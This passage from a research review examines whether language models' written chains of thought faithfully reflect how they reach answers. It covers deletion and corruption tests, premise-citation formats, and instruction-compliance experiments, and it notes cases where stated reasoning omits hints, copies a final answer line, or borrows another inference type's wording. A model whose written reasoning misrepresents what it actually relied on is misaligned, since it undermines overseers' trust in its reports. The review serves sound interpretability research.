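Basu and Chakraborty anticipate the objection, but their answer gets the arithmetic backwards. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on the reviews would imply at least 1,000 independent routes, which is absurd for a two-way choice. But if necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1 divided by necessity, so 1,000 is the maximum number of routes, not the minimum. Two routes are already enough for a necessity of zero, as the multiplication example shows.

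Their own experiment with invented reviews fits the redundancy explanation. Some reviews contained a single clue to the writer's opinion, and others contained conflicting clues, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. When the clues conflicted, necessity rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. Removing one sentence of reasoning can change the answer when the sentences conflict, but makes little difference when they all agree. The same models therefore seemed to depend more on their reasoning when each sentence added more.

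High necessity is limited evidence of faithfulness. Deleting a sentence may confuse the model, but the test assumes that the model treats the shortened text as normal reasoning. Even a step that the model needs may leave out why the model wrote it, as with the unmentioned hints.

### Where the answer stands in the text

Chains of thought often end by stating the answer, and many benchmark solutions use a fixed form such as "The answer is 24." A model that reads such a chain can copy the answer from the last line without following the steps. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows that such copying can distort the results of tests that corrupt the reasoning.

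Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, ready-made solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted the first, middle or last third by changing numbers and operations. Corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. The last third also contained the answer line, so the drop may not show that the final reasoning steps matter most.

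Several controls separate the two explanations:

- Question only. Without any solution, the model was right 6% of the time, so it was not simply solving the problems from the question.
- Answer line removed. With the reasoning intact but the answer line gone, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76. Removing one line therefore eliminated about 95% of the effect. The largest remaining drop, 6 points, came from corrupting the middle.
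- Answer moved. Garcia put a wrong answer at the end of otherwise correct solutions, and Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time. When the same wrong answer stood in a header before the question, the model followed it 2% of the time.
- Reasoning and answer line varied separately. The table gives Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on 300 problems in each condition.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
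|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

When the answer line was correct, corrupting the reasoning made little difference to accuracy. But when the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40% (right-hand column), so the model did not ignore the steps.

The size of the distortion depends on the model. For Qwen 2.5-7B, removing the answer line reduced the effect by 89%, from 97 points to 10.5, but on only 76 problems that the model solved in both formats. Across all 300 problems, removing the line cut the model's accuracy from 61% to 27% before any corruption, which makes the full comparison hard to interpret. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reduction was 88%. The 32-billion-parameter model solved every problem without an answer line, even when Garcia corrupted the last third, and followed a wrong answer line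 only 1% of the time. It is unknown whether the distortion affects larger models, but these results suggest that it may be small.

A model can also use reasoning steps differently when reading a finished solution than when writing one. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own reasoning and asked for an answer. The model was right 2% of the time after the first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third, and 56% after the whole chain, so the steps evidently helped it reach the answer as it wrote. Yet when Garcia gave the model back its own reasoning with a wrong answer at the end, it followed that answer 69% of the time.

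The problem affects the earlier tests to different degrees. Garcia presents one experiment as a rerun of the 2023 method, but Lanham and colleagues let the model rewrite everything after an inserted mistake, so no old answer line was left to copy. The problem is more likely to affect their truncation test. They observed that the model almost always stated its answer in the last steps, and on AQuA its answers seldom matched the original until the final two sentences. Some of that late change may come from reading the stated answer. In the deletion test, a sentence that states the answer can remain when another is deleted, which would lower the necessity score even if the model had needed the other steps to reach the answer.

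### The point at which the answer settles

Long chains of thought often continue after the model has found its answer. To find out where the answer settles, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped three open reasoning models after each sentence and made them answer. They recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in whatever answer it was about to give after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence most:

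i* = argmax (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

The experiments used only questions that the model got wrong without reasoning, taken from benchmarks in mathematics, logic and science. Confidence usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of competition problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B, and 43% to 68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b. Much of the text after the boundary was hedging and rechecking.

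Before the boundary, the model in many runs became confident in a different answer and then revised it. Those runs were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer.

The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on harder competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is uneven because in the first condition they also removed the later text, so the model had only the altered part to work from. In the second, it still had an intact first part, which was enough by itself to produce the answer. Changing half of the later numbers still altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text can overturn an answer, though it seldom does when unaltered.

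A recheck that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, but the same recheck might have changed a wrong answer, so the lack of an effect doesn't show that rechecking is useless. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later text useless, since they measured only its effect on an answer they forced the model to give. They also trained a detector to recognise the boundary from the model's internal activations and stop the reasoning there. On one mathematics benchmark, the model then used 39% fewer tokens and kept 89% of its original accuracy. With a more cautious setting, it used 26% fewer tokens and kept 98%.

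The jump in confidence may also mark the sentence where the model first writes its answer. Even then, the model may have needed the earlier reasoning to reach that sentence.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the influence of each step in smaller models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and record how far the correct answer's lead over the best alternative shrinks. The lead is a difference between the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, scaled so that models can be compared:

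loss = 100 × (original lead − lead after corruption) / |original lead|

A loss of 100 means the lead has disappeared, and a negative loss means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer. One task, PrOntoQA, consists of deductions about invented categories, and a typical corruption changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus." The average loss on this task was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama 3.1 and −52 for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 was 99% accurate on the task, so it could write out deductions and answer correctly without its answers depending on them. Its loss on mathematics problems was 61, so it did depend on its written reasoning there.

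Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon", the step with the greatest average influence, 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. Their detailed results range more widely, from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. In the second case the horizon is the last step, so there can be no decline after it. One would also expect a late peak if the last step states the conclusion. They acknowledge the redundancy problem as well. A small loss may mean that the model relied little on the corrupted step, or that the earlier steps were already enough.

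### Dependence on the stated support

All the tests so far ask whether the final answer depends on the text. Liu and colleagues also ask whether each step depends on the earlier steps that appear to justify it. They have a language model draw a graph of the reasoning, with links from each step's supporting steps to the step itself. They then divide the step's dependence on earlier text into two parts, where q is the question, Aᵢ is the step and Sᵢ is its support:

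supported part = I(Aᵢ ; Sᵢ | q)

unsupported part = I(Aᵢ ; other earlier steps | q, Sᵢ)

Each I is a conditional mutual information, the measure used earlier for completeness. The unfaithfulness score is the unsupported part as a share of the total. The score rises if a step appears to follow from steps 1 and 2 but the model's prediction of it also depends heavily on step 3. Both parts are conditioned on the question, so neither directly measures what the step draws from the question alone.

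The second dimension, called efficiency, is whether a step leads to the answer. Steps with no path to the answer in the graph are side branches, and the inefficiency score is the share of all dependence that goes into producing them. For Qwen3-30B, the score was 36% on a mathematics benchmark and 55% on questions that require combining several facts. Removing the side branches and asking for the answer again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and benchmark.

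To check the unfaithfulness score, the researchers gave models private information and told them not to mention it. When they gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer and said that an expert agreed with it, the score for the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on the mathematics benchmark, while the score for the whole response barely changed. When they supplied an outline of the intermediate steps instead, the score for the whole response rose from 26% to 33% on the fact-combining questions, but only from 17.7% to 18.9% in mathematics. The score therefore rises roughly where it should, though some of the increases are small.

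Unfaithfulness rose with the model's uncertainty about its answer, when measured at the answer step. It had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct.

The measure is less vulnerable to the redundancy objection than deletion because it compares whole sets of earlier steps instead of removing one at a time. However, if the language model that draws the graph omits a real supporting step, the measure will count legitimate dependence on that step as unfaithful. A format that requires the reasoning model to name its premises would supply the graph's links directly, and the same comparison could test whether the model relied on those premises.

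## Steps with two premises for each conclusion

Some formats require a model to name the premises behind each step of its reasoning. The strictest, from *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), requires exactly two premises for every conclusion, each with a fixed role. Earlier formats allow any number of premises, cover only deduction, or have a model add the premises afterwards, but there is more evidence on whether they improve the reasoning.

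### Paired roles

In ARCHE, the model writes its reasoning as a tree of sentences. Arrows run from premises to conclusions, and a label on each arrow gives the premise's role. Every conclusion needs one of three pairs:

| Type | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: a general principle | Case: an instance that falls under the rule | What the rule implies for the case |
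| Induction | Case: a specific observation | Common feature: a pattern across several cases | A general rule |
| Abduction | Phenomenon: an observation that needs explaining | Knowledge: a known fact or mechanism | A hypothesis that would explain the observation |

A conclusion can serve as a premise for a later step, and all the steps must lead to a single final conclusion.

The pairs for deduction and abduction match Peirce's bean examples, but the pair for induction does not. Peirce's two premises are that the beans came from the bag and that they are white, so all the generalising happens in the step. In ARCHE, the common-feature premise states a pattern across several cases, so some of the generalising happens before the step. Li and colleagues are also inconsistent about the number of cases. Their prompt requires exactly two arrows to each conclusion, but the program that checks the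 trees accepts any number of cases alongside one common feature.

An invented example shows how the three types fit together. A nurse arrives at a clinic one morning and finds that the vaccine in the fridge has spoiled.

| Step | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Abduction | Phenomenon: the vaccine has spoiled | Knowledge: a long power cut warms the fridge and spoils vaccine | There was a power cut overnight |
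| 2. Induction | Case: the power failed in January, April and June | Common feature: the fridge clock reset each time | Power cuts reset the fridge clock |
| 3. Deduction | Rule: power cuts reset the fridge clock (from step 2) | Case: there was a power cut overnight (from step 1) | The fridge clock has reset |

Step 1 is a guess, since someone may have left the fridge door open. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an inference of this form, treated as a deduction, commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Step 2 generalises from three power cuts to all of them. Step 3 is valid, but its premises are the uncertain conclusions of steps 1 and 2, and the format has no place to record how uncertain they are. If the nurse considers the power cut 70% likely and the rule 90% likely, and the two are independent, the chance that both premises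 are true is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%.

The nurse can now look at the clock. If it shows the right time, either there was no power cut or the rule has exceptions. The tree makes it easy to find the steps that led to each claim.

### Results on scientific papers

Li and colleagues tested whether models could write such trees for the reasoning in published science. They used the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* articles from 2025, half in biology and half in the physical sciences. GPT-4o split these introductions, and the abstracts of the papers they cited, into more than 38,000 short claims. Each tested model had to reconstruct the reasoning that led to each article's main idea and mark each sentence in its tree with a code for its source, using (0,0,0) for anything the model added itself.

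A program then checked the tree's structure. If it found a fault, such as a mismatched pair or an isolated sentence, the model received a description of the fault and tried again. The share of papers that needed this second attempt ranged from 53% for DeepSeek-R1 to 83% for Claude Opus 4.

The researchers calculated two scores:

edge accuracy = correct steps / all steps attempted

entity coverage = core concepts that appear in correct steps / all core concepts

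A step with a mismatched pair counts as incorrect. For every other step, three models vote on whether the conclusion follows from the premises, given the type of inference. If a tree has 12 steps, 4 of them with mismatched pairs, and the models accept 5 of the other 8, its edge accuracy is 5/12, or 42%. OpenAI's o3 extracted the core concepts, usually 8 to 10 for each article, from the article's main idea.

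| Model | Edge accuracy | Entity coverage | Steps per tree | Correct steps per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4% | 54.1% | 13.2 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 56.7% | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| o3 | 35.6% | 60.5% | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Grok-3 | 33.1% | 53.8% | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.8% | 53.1% | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 28.2% | 55.3% | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.2% | 69.7% | 11.0 | 3.3 |
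| Grok-4 | 22.2% | 61.7% | 20.1 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.1% | 28.7% | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 24.3% | 9.2 | 1.2 |

No model got even half of its steps right. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do much better.

Many steps failed because they were malformed. Among well-formed steps, the judges accepted 57% to 63% of GPT-4o's, depending on the type, and 74% to 87% of Grok-3's. Since only 15.8% of all GPT-4o's steps were correct, roughly three-quarters of its steps must have been malformed. The conclusion of one bad tree is that solar-powered devices for converting carbon dioxide in seawater are worth developing. Its premises are that the world needs new ways to capture carbon, that seawater could capture it on a large scale, and that the devices are suitable. This is a sensible summary, but all three premises are labeled as deduction cases, and the tree has no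 rule.

Li and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the models lack a genuine grasp of reasoning. A model can follow an argument and still fail to express it in an unfamiliar notation. The models were also told in the prompt that more nodes would earn a higher score, although every weak step lowers edge accuracy. Grok-4 wrote 20 steps per tree and got 4.9 right, while o3 got as many right with fewer than 12.

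The judging is another source of uncertainty. The panel agreed with human annotators more than 88% of the time, but on a sample with equal numbers of split and unanimous votes, so its accuracy on a typical step may be different. The judges were o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also taking the test. (An appendix lists GPT-4o instead of Claude.)

ARCHE tests whether a model can write well-formed, typed steps about somebody else's argument, but not whether the model's own reasoning is faithful, because there is no separate answer that could depend on the steps. ARCHE also has no reference trees for the articles, so a step can count as correct even if the scientists reached their idea in another way.

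### Looser formats

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, divided each step between two models:

1. The selection model sees the question and a list of numbered statements. It outputs only the labels of the statements it wants to use, such as "sentence 3".
2. A program replaces the labels with the statements themselves.
3. The inference model sees these statements, but not the question, and writes a conclusion.
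4. The conclusion joins the list, and the cycle repeats until a third model, the halter, judges that the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question.

One of their questions is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model picks the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. The inference model concludes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. The next cycle combines this conclusion with a statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, which leads to the answer "increasing the number of runways".

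Because the selection model can output only labels, it can't invent a premise. The inference model isn't given the question, so it can't work backwards from it. On multiple-choice questions, the halter picks an option using only the last conclusion and the list of options. The design therefore removes most of the question's direct influence on the answer, although the question still affects which statements the selection model picks.

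*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a format called Natural Program, in which one model writes the whole solution. The model first lists the facts in the question as numbered premises. Each step then begins with its own number and those of the premises it uses, such as "#4 (by #1 #2)". To check a step, a model reads only that step and the premises it cites.

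*SR-FoT* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a syllogism over five prompts. The model explains the question, proposes a general rule (the major premise), writes a question about the specific fact needed to apply the rule, answers it to get the minor premise, and draws the conclusion. The two premises correspond to ARCHE's rule and case. Each prompt includes only part of the earlier text. The prompt for the minor premise, for example, leaves out the original question. The last prompt includes it again, so the model could still answer directly from the question without using the premises.

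With the fourth format, the model reasons freely and the premises come later. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call the result a PARC. A model reads a finished solution and links each step to the earlier steps that it depends on. The premises P of a step s must be enough to verify it, and none of them may be superfluous:

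F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P

F is 1 if the step can be verified from the given premises and 0 otherwise. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a more recent tool that uses GPT-5 to find premises in much the same way.

### Effects on accuracy

Creswell and Shanahan's system gave more correct answers than a single model trained to write a proof followed by an answer, but most of the improvement came from parts of the system other than separating selection from inference. The table compares versions built from models with 7 billion parameters. ProofWriter is a set of logic problems, and EntailmentBankQA is a set of school science questions supplied with the relevant facts. "Search" means the system generates several candidate steps at each point and keeps the most promising.

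| System | ProofWriter | EntailmentBankQA | EntailmentBankQA with irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes proof and answer | 65.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| One model writes proof, halter answers | 79.9% | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| Selection and inference, halter answers | 78.3% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| One model writes proof, halter answers, with search | 85.4% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection and inference, halter answers, with search | 88.1% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

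Without search, separating selection from inference made the system slightly less accurate on all three tests. With search, it gained 2.7 points on ProofWriter and lost 3.3 on the science questions with irrelevant facts.

Natural Program also had little effect on accuracy in most tasks. Ling and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write ten solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Compared with free-form chain of thought, the format changed accuracy by −0.6 to +2.5 points on five benchmarks. On a sixth, which involves joining the last letters of several words, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.0%. Discarding solutions that failed verification then lowered accuracy on all six by 0.1 to 1.0 points, partly because some of them had reached the right answer by faulty steps.

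SR-FoT raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary chain of thought, across three models and three sets of questions, but it uses five prompts where chain of thought uses one. Wan and colleagues also report results for a more demanding baseline, a vote over ten sampled chains of thought. A single run of SR-FoT did better than the vote in five of the nine combinations of model and question set, worse in three, and equally well in one.

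The separate stages seem to matter more than the syllogism. DeepSeek-V2 answered 91.8% of science questions correctly with the full method, but fewer when it wrote both premises and the answer in one response. Wan and colleagues report 87.7% for the single response in one table and 89.8% in another. Free-form chain of thought scored 88.6%, between those two figures, so it is unclear whether asking for a syllogism in a single response helps at all.

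### Effects on error detection

The evidence for error detection is stronger. Ling and colleagues collected equal numbers of valid and faulty reasoning chains and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to tell them apart. When it read a whole free-form solution at once, it caught only 7% of the faulty cases and accepted 97% of the valid ones. With Natural Program and step-by-step checks, it caught 54% and accepted 85%, raising overall accuracy from 52% to 69%.

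When the model checked each step with all the earlier text in view, accuracy was 57%, 12 points lower than when it saw only the cited premises. The model also needed an example of a check in the prompt; without one, accuracy was 53%.

Faulty solutions would probably be less common in ordinary use than in this sample. If 80 of 100 solutions were valid, the checker would wrongly reject 12 of them and correctly reject about 11 of the 20 faulty ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. The checker caught 84% of the errors in school mathematics but only 6% in the last-letter task, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and there is nothing irrelevant to remove.

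PARC achieves similar gains without requiring the reasoning model to follow a format. Mukherjee and colleagues had several models classify the steps of mathematics solutions, first using all the earlier text and then using only the premises that the same model had identified. They report improvements of 6 to 16 percentage points, but their detailed results range more widely, from a 5-point loss for Llama 3.1 8B on competition problems to a 17-point gain for Qwen 2.5 72B on school mathematics.

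Much of the gain comes from *accumulation errors*, which are steps that follow correctly from their premises when one of those premises is wrong. If a model writes "12 × 15 = 190" and then "190 / 2 = 95", the first step contains a mistake and the second is an accumulation error. The table shows how often two models classified each kind of step correctly in solutions with wrong answers.

| Kind of step | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier text | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier text | GPT-4o, premises only |
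|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Contains a mistake | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The large improvement on accumulation errors is partly due to how they were detected. In the full-text condition, the model had to recognise these errors itself. In the premises condition, the model only had to find the original mistakes and the links between steps, and a program then found the accumulation errors by following the links from each mistaken step. The improvement on steps with their own mistakes, 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, is better evidence that a shorter context helps a model judge a step.

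The method also raises more false alarms, especially with small models. On correct solutions to school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 92% to 65%, while GPT-4o's rose slightly. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. In a manual check of 71 samples, the researchers disagreed with 4 of its premise labels and 5 of its error labels.

Larger models are good at finding the premises. Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of them on all four sets of problems, though 19% to 30% of the premises it named were unnecessary. The solutions it read were already divided into steps. In *LLMSR@XLLM25*, Li, Wan and Sui (2025) gave an older Llama model with 8 billion parameters the harder job of dividing solutions to logic questions into statements and matching each to its evidence. It scored 75 out of 100 for listing the conditions in the question, but 20 for pairing statements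 with evidence. Its score fell to 12 when it also had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

### Effects on the steps themselves

A better checker makes the steps more valid only if someone uses it to reject or repair them. Few of these studies measure the validity of the steps directly.

Creswell and Shanahan call a chain of reasoning valid if it is *connected*, meaning that every premise is a supplied statement or an earlier conclusion, and if each conclusion follows from its premises. Their system does very well on the first condition. It made up facts in at most 1% of the science problems, while a single model that wrote the proof and answer together did so in 10%, or 60% when the problems included irrelevant facts. The system does not guarantee the second condition. If the selection model picks two unrelated statements, the inference model may write nonsense.

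To evaluate SR-FoT, people read 50 responses per dataset and judged a response rigorous if every step was factually correct and followed logically. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of rigorous responses rose from 38 to 41 on science questions, from 44 to 46 on general-knowledge questions and from 40 to 48 on reading comprehension. The first two differences could easily be chance. Because the criterion includes factual correctness, the counts measure something closer to soundness than validity.

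Most of SR-FoT's remaining errors occurred before the final inference. In samples of 50 wrong answers from each dataset, the final inference was at fault in 18% to 32%, and the rest came from the premises or from the question meant to produce the minor premise. In one example that the model answered correctly, it had to say which of "bib", "job" and "sob" does not rhyme with the others. The major premise was that rhyming words have similar ending sounds, and the minor premise was that "bib" has a different ending sound, which already amounts to the answer. The conclusion follows, but the difficult part was finding the minor premise, and the syllogism does not show how the model found it.

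### Arguments that do not fit the pairs

Many ordinary inferences need more than two premises. Creswell and Shanahan let their selection model choose any number of statements because some ProofWriter rules have several conditions. For example, under the rule that anything big, green and rough is kind, concluding that the bear is kind requires the rule and three facts about the bear.

A two-premise format can still express this argument by splitting it into steps. Each step merges two statements into one, so an argument with n premises takes n − 1 steps, or three in this case. The model could combine "the bear is big" with "the bear is green", then add "the bear is rough", and finally apply the rule. The first two steps are valid deductions, but neither has a rule and a case as its premises. To satisfy ARCHE, the model would have to rewrite the rule as a chain of conditions ("if something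 is big, then if it is green...") and apply one condition at a time. The result is correct but longer, with more places for a labelling mistake.

Some inferences need only one premise. For example, "No fish are mammals" alone implies that no mammals are fish. A format that requires two premises forces the model to add one that the conclusion doesn't need.

### Unstated premises

Two named premises may look sufficient only because the reader supplies a third. Ling and colleagues give the example of asking how many apples someone eats in November at 4 a day. The answer depends on November having 30 days, which is not stated in the question. Natural Program allows a step to use such common knowledge without listing it, and the checker is supposed to flag the error if the model uses 29 days instead.

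An assumption about what a word means is harder to notice. In another of their examples, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then receives more pennies. GPT-3.5-turbo converted the quarters into pennies and started from 267. The checker missed the mistake because the step follows if "pennies" means an amount of money instead of a kind of coin.

A format can require the model to write such assumptions down. ARCHE has its code for added sentences, and *VeriCoT* (2025), which translates steps into formal logic, asks a model for extra premises when a step does not follow from what came before. Some extra premises are harmless, such as "a father is a parent", but the right one can make any step valid. The earlier fallacious argument that graphite is a metal because both metals and graphite conduct electricity becomes valid if the model adds "only metals conduct electricity". The error is then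 in a premise, and a test of validity will not detect it. VeriCoT drops added premises that contradict earlier statements, but this one contradicts neither of the two original premises.

### Cited premises and used premises

A model can calculate a step correctly but cite too few premises for it. In one of Ling and colleagues' problems, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less fell in April. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches, but it cited only the premise about the difference. The citation is an incomplete record of what the model used, because the calculation also needed the March figure. The checker caught this error because the cited premise was not enough to support the step.

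No such check would work if the cited premises were sufficient but the model had relied on something else. Suppose the nurse asked a model what happened to the vaccine, and the prompt also contained a message from the electricity company about an overnight power cut. The model could take its answer from the message and still write step 1 of the tree with a correct pair of premises.

Another problem with PARC is that the model that adds the links works from the finished text. It identifies what would justify each step, and sometimes there is more than one candidate. If two earlier calculations both give 180, either could support the next step, and it cannot tell from the text alone which one the model that wrote the reasoning relied on. The measure from Liu and colleagues exists because the steps that justify a conclusion can differ from those that influence a model's prediction.

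Creswell and Shanahan's design avoids much of this problem by controlling what each model is given. The inference model can't use uncited statements from the list, though it could still use knowledge from its training. Creswell and Shanahan tested whether the system relied on the supplied statements by replacing them with statements from an unrelated science problem. The system's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%, while that of a single model that wrote the proof and answer together fell from 64.6% to 30.0%. On ProofWriter, they removed the facts and left only the rules, which made a correct proof impossible. The single model's accuracy fell by just 4 points, to 61.2%, so its proofs had contributed little to its answers. The divided system's accuracy fell by 49 points, mostly because it now replied that it did not know.

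Some evidence suggests that models represent premise links internally, even when the output format doesn't require them. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, trained simple classifiers called probes on the internal activations of Qwen3 models as they read ProofWriter problems. The probes could partly recover which statements lead directly to which others in the correct proof. As the model wrote its reasoning, the recovered structure became clearer in runs that ended with a correct answer but stayed roughly the same in runs that ended with a wrong one. Adjusting the activations towards the correct structure also turned some wrong answers into right ones, which suggests that the structure plays a part in the reasoning. But because the probes were trained to detect the links in the correct proof rather than those the model writes down, they don't show whether a model used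 the premises it cited.

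## Telling a model which kind of inference to use

A prompt can tell a model which type of inference to use, such as abduction, without prescribing how it should cite its premises. Compliance is easiest to test when the requested type doesn't suit the question, because the model then can't comply by reasoning as it normally would. Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) ran this test on eight models in *Compliance versus Sensibility*.

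### Suitable and unsuitable instructions

Tan and colleagues wrote three prompts, each of which casts the model as a logician and describes a procedure:

- Deduction: apply a general rule to specific observations and derive a logically certain conclusion.
- Induction: infer the most probable general rule that explains a set of observations, then use it to predict new ones.
- Abduction: given a rule and an observation, propose the simplest and most probable hypothesis that would explain what was observed.

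The questions came from four datasets. The task in FOLIO is to determine whether a claim follows from a set of premises, which requires deduction. In SPR, it is to predict the next number in a sequence, which requires induction. In αNLI, it is to choose which of two events more plausibly happened between the given beginning and end of a story, which requires abduction. In RECV, it is to check real claims from Wikipedia and Twitter against evidence. Human annotators had marked each of these claims as needing deduction or abduction.

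The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, and two sizes each of Olmo, Qwen and Llama. GPT-5.1 then judged which type of reasoning each chain of thought mainly used, except for its own responses, which Gemini 3 Flash judged. On 360 responses that people had also labelled, the two judges matched the human label 89% and 88% of the time. Gemini's errors were mostly on abduction, which it often labelled as induction.

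In 43.5% of all runs, the models ignored the instruction and used the type of inference that suited the question. They followed an unsuitable instruction in 18.6% and did neither in 5.7%. Every question was run with all three instructions, one of which always suited it, so a third of the runs contained no conflict. The last column of the table gives the shares for the other two-thirds.

| Outcome | Share of all runs | Share of conflicting runs |
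|---|---|---|
| Used the suitable type, against the instruction | 43.5% | 65% |
| Followed an unsuitable instruction | 18.6% | 28% |
| Did neither | 5.7% | 7% |
| Followed a suitable instruction | 32.2% | – |

When the instruction named the suitable type of inference, the models used it about 97% of the time. This is weak evidence that they were following the instruction, since they usually chose the suitable type even when told not to.

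Overall compliance ranged from 39% for Olmo 3 7B to 65% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that ignored every instruction and always used the suitable type would score 33%, so the instructions had little effect on Olmo 3 7B. The larger Qwen and Olmo models complied more than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama complied less. Turning on Qwen's built-in thinking mode made it comply less and use the suitable type more. Tan and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how developers train the models after the initial training on text.

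Models may sometimes appear to ignore the prompt because induction and abduction overlap. Given a number sequence, the model must find the most probable rule that explains the numbers under the induction prompt, and the most probable hypothesis that explains them under the abduction prompt. A model that writes "each number is double the one before" has arguably done both, but the judge must choose one label.

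### Effects on accuracy

Naming the suitable type of inference did not reliably produce more correct answers. The table shows averages of the results Tan and colleagues report for the eight models.

| Dataset | Suitable type | Told to use deduction | Told to use induction | Told to use abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Deduction | 73.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| SPR | Induction | 66.6% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
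| αNLI | Abduction | 67.2% | 70.3% | 74.1% |
| RECV | Deduction or abduction | 76.6% | 79.6% | 80.2% |

The suitable instruction gave the best average on FOLIO and αNLI but the worst on SPR. On RECV, the induction prompt did better than the deduction prompt, even though no question required induction.

The differences on αNLI came almost entirely from the two Olmo models. With the deduction prompt they scored 25% and 33%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. They may have chosen neither option because neither event followed with certainty, or failed to put their answer in the required tags. The other six models averaged between 78% and 80% with every prompt.

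Tan and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, which groups responses by the kind of reasoning the model actually wrote. On FOLIO, Qwen3 32B was right 84% of the time when it followed the instruction to use deduction, 81% when it used deduction despite being told to reason differently, and 53% when it followed an unsuitable instruction. They put the advantage of suitable reasoning on FOLIO at 20 to 40 points, though it ranges from about 7 to 46 across individual models. On RECV the gaps were much smaller, and several models did slightly better when they followed an unsuitable instruction.

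These gaps probably overstate the harm done by unsuitable reasoning. The experimenters chose the instruction but did not control whether the model followed it, and the model may have followed it more often on questions that were hard for it. In the first comparison, which does not have this problem, an unsuitable instruction lowered the score on FOLIO by about 4 points.

### Imitating the vocabulary of a type

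A model can use the language of one type of inference while carrying out another. In one FOLIO question, Tan and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to use abduction to decide whether Montana is home to the city of Missoula. One premise was that Montana includes the cities of Butte, Helena and Missoula. The model wrote that it would look for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", and then accepted the claim because the premise directly supported it.

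This is a deduction from one premise, and the judge correctly classified it as one. The response does not identify a puzzling observation or compare possible explanations, but a program that searched for words such as "hypothesis" would have counted it as abduction.

A model's label for its own step has the same weakness, because the model writes both the label and the step. ARCHE's paired roles make a false label somewhat easier to spot. To present the Missoula step as an abduction, the model would have to label one premise as a phenomenon and another as the knowledge that explains it, and a reader could see that neither description fits. But someone still has to read the premises and the conclusion to check.

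Tan and colleagues' experiment measures whether Llama followed the instruction about which kind of inference to use, not whether its written reasoning was faithful. Their evidence is not enough to support their description of the abductive wording as a facade that masks the model's true reasoning process. The judge read only the text, so its verdict of "deduction" describes only the text. They did not delete or alter any reasoning to see whether the answer changed, and the question was so easy that Llama might have answered it correctly without writing any reasoning.

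### Confidence and internal activations

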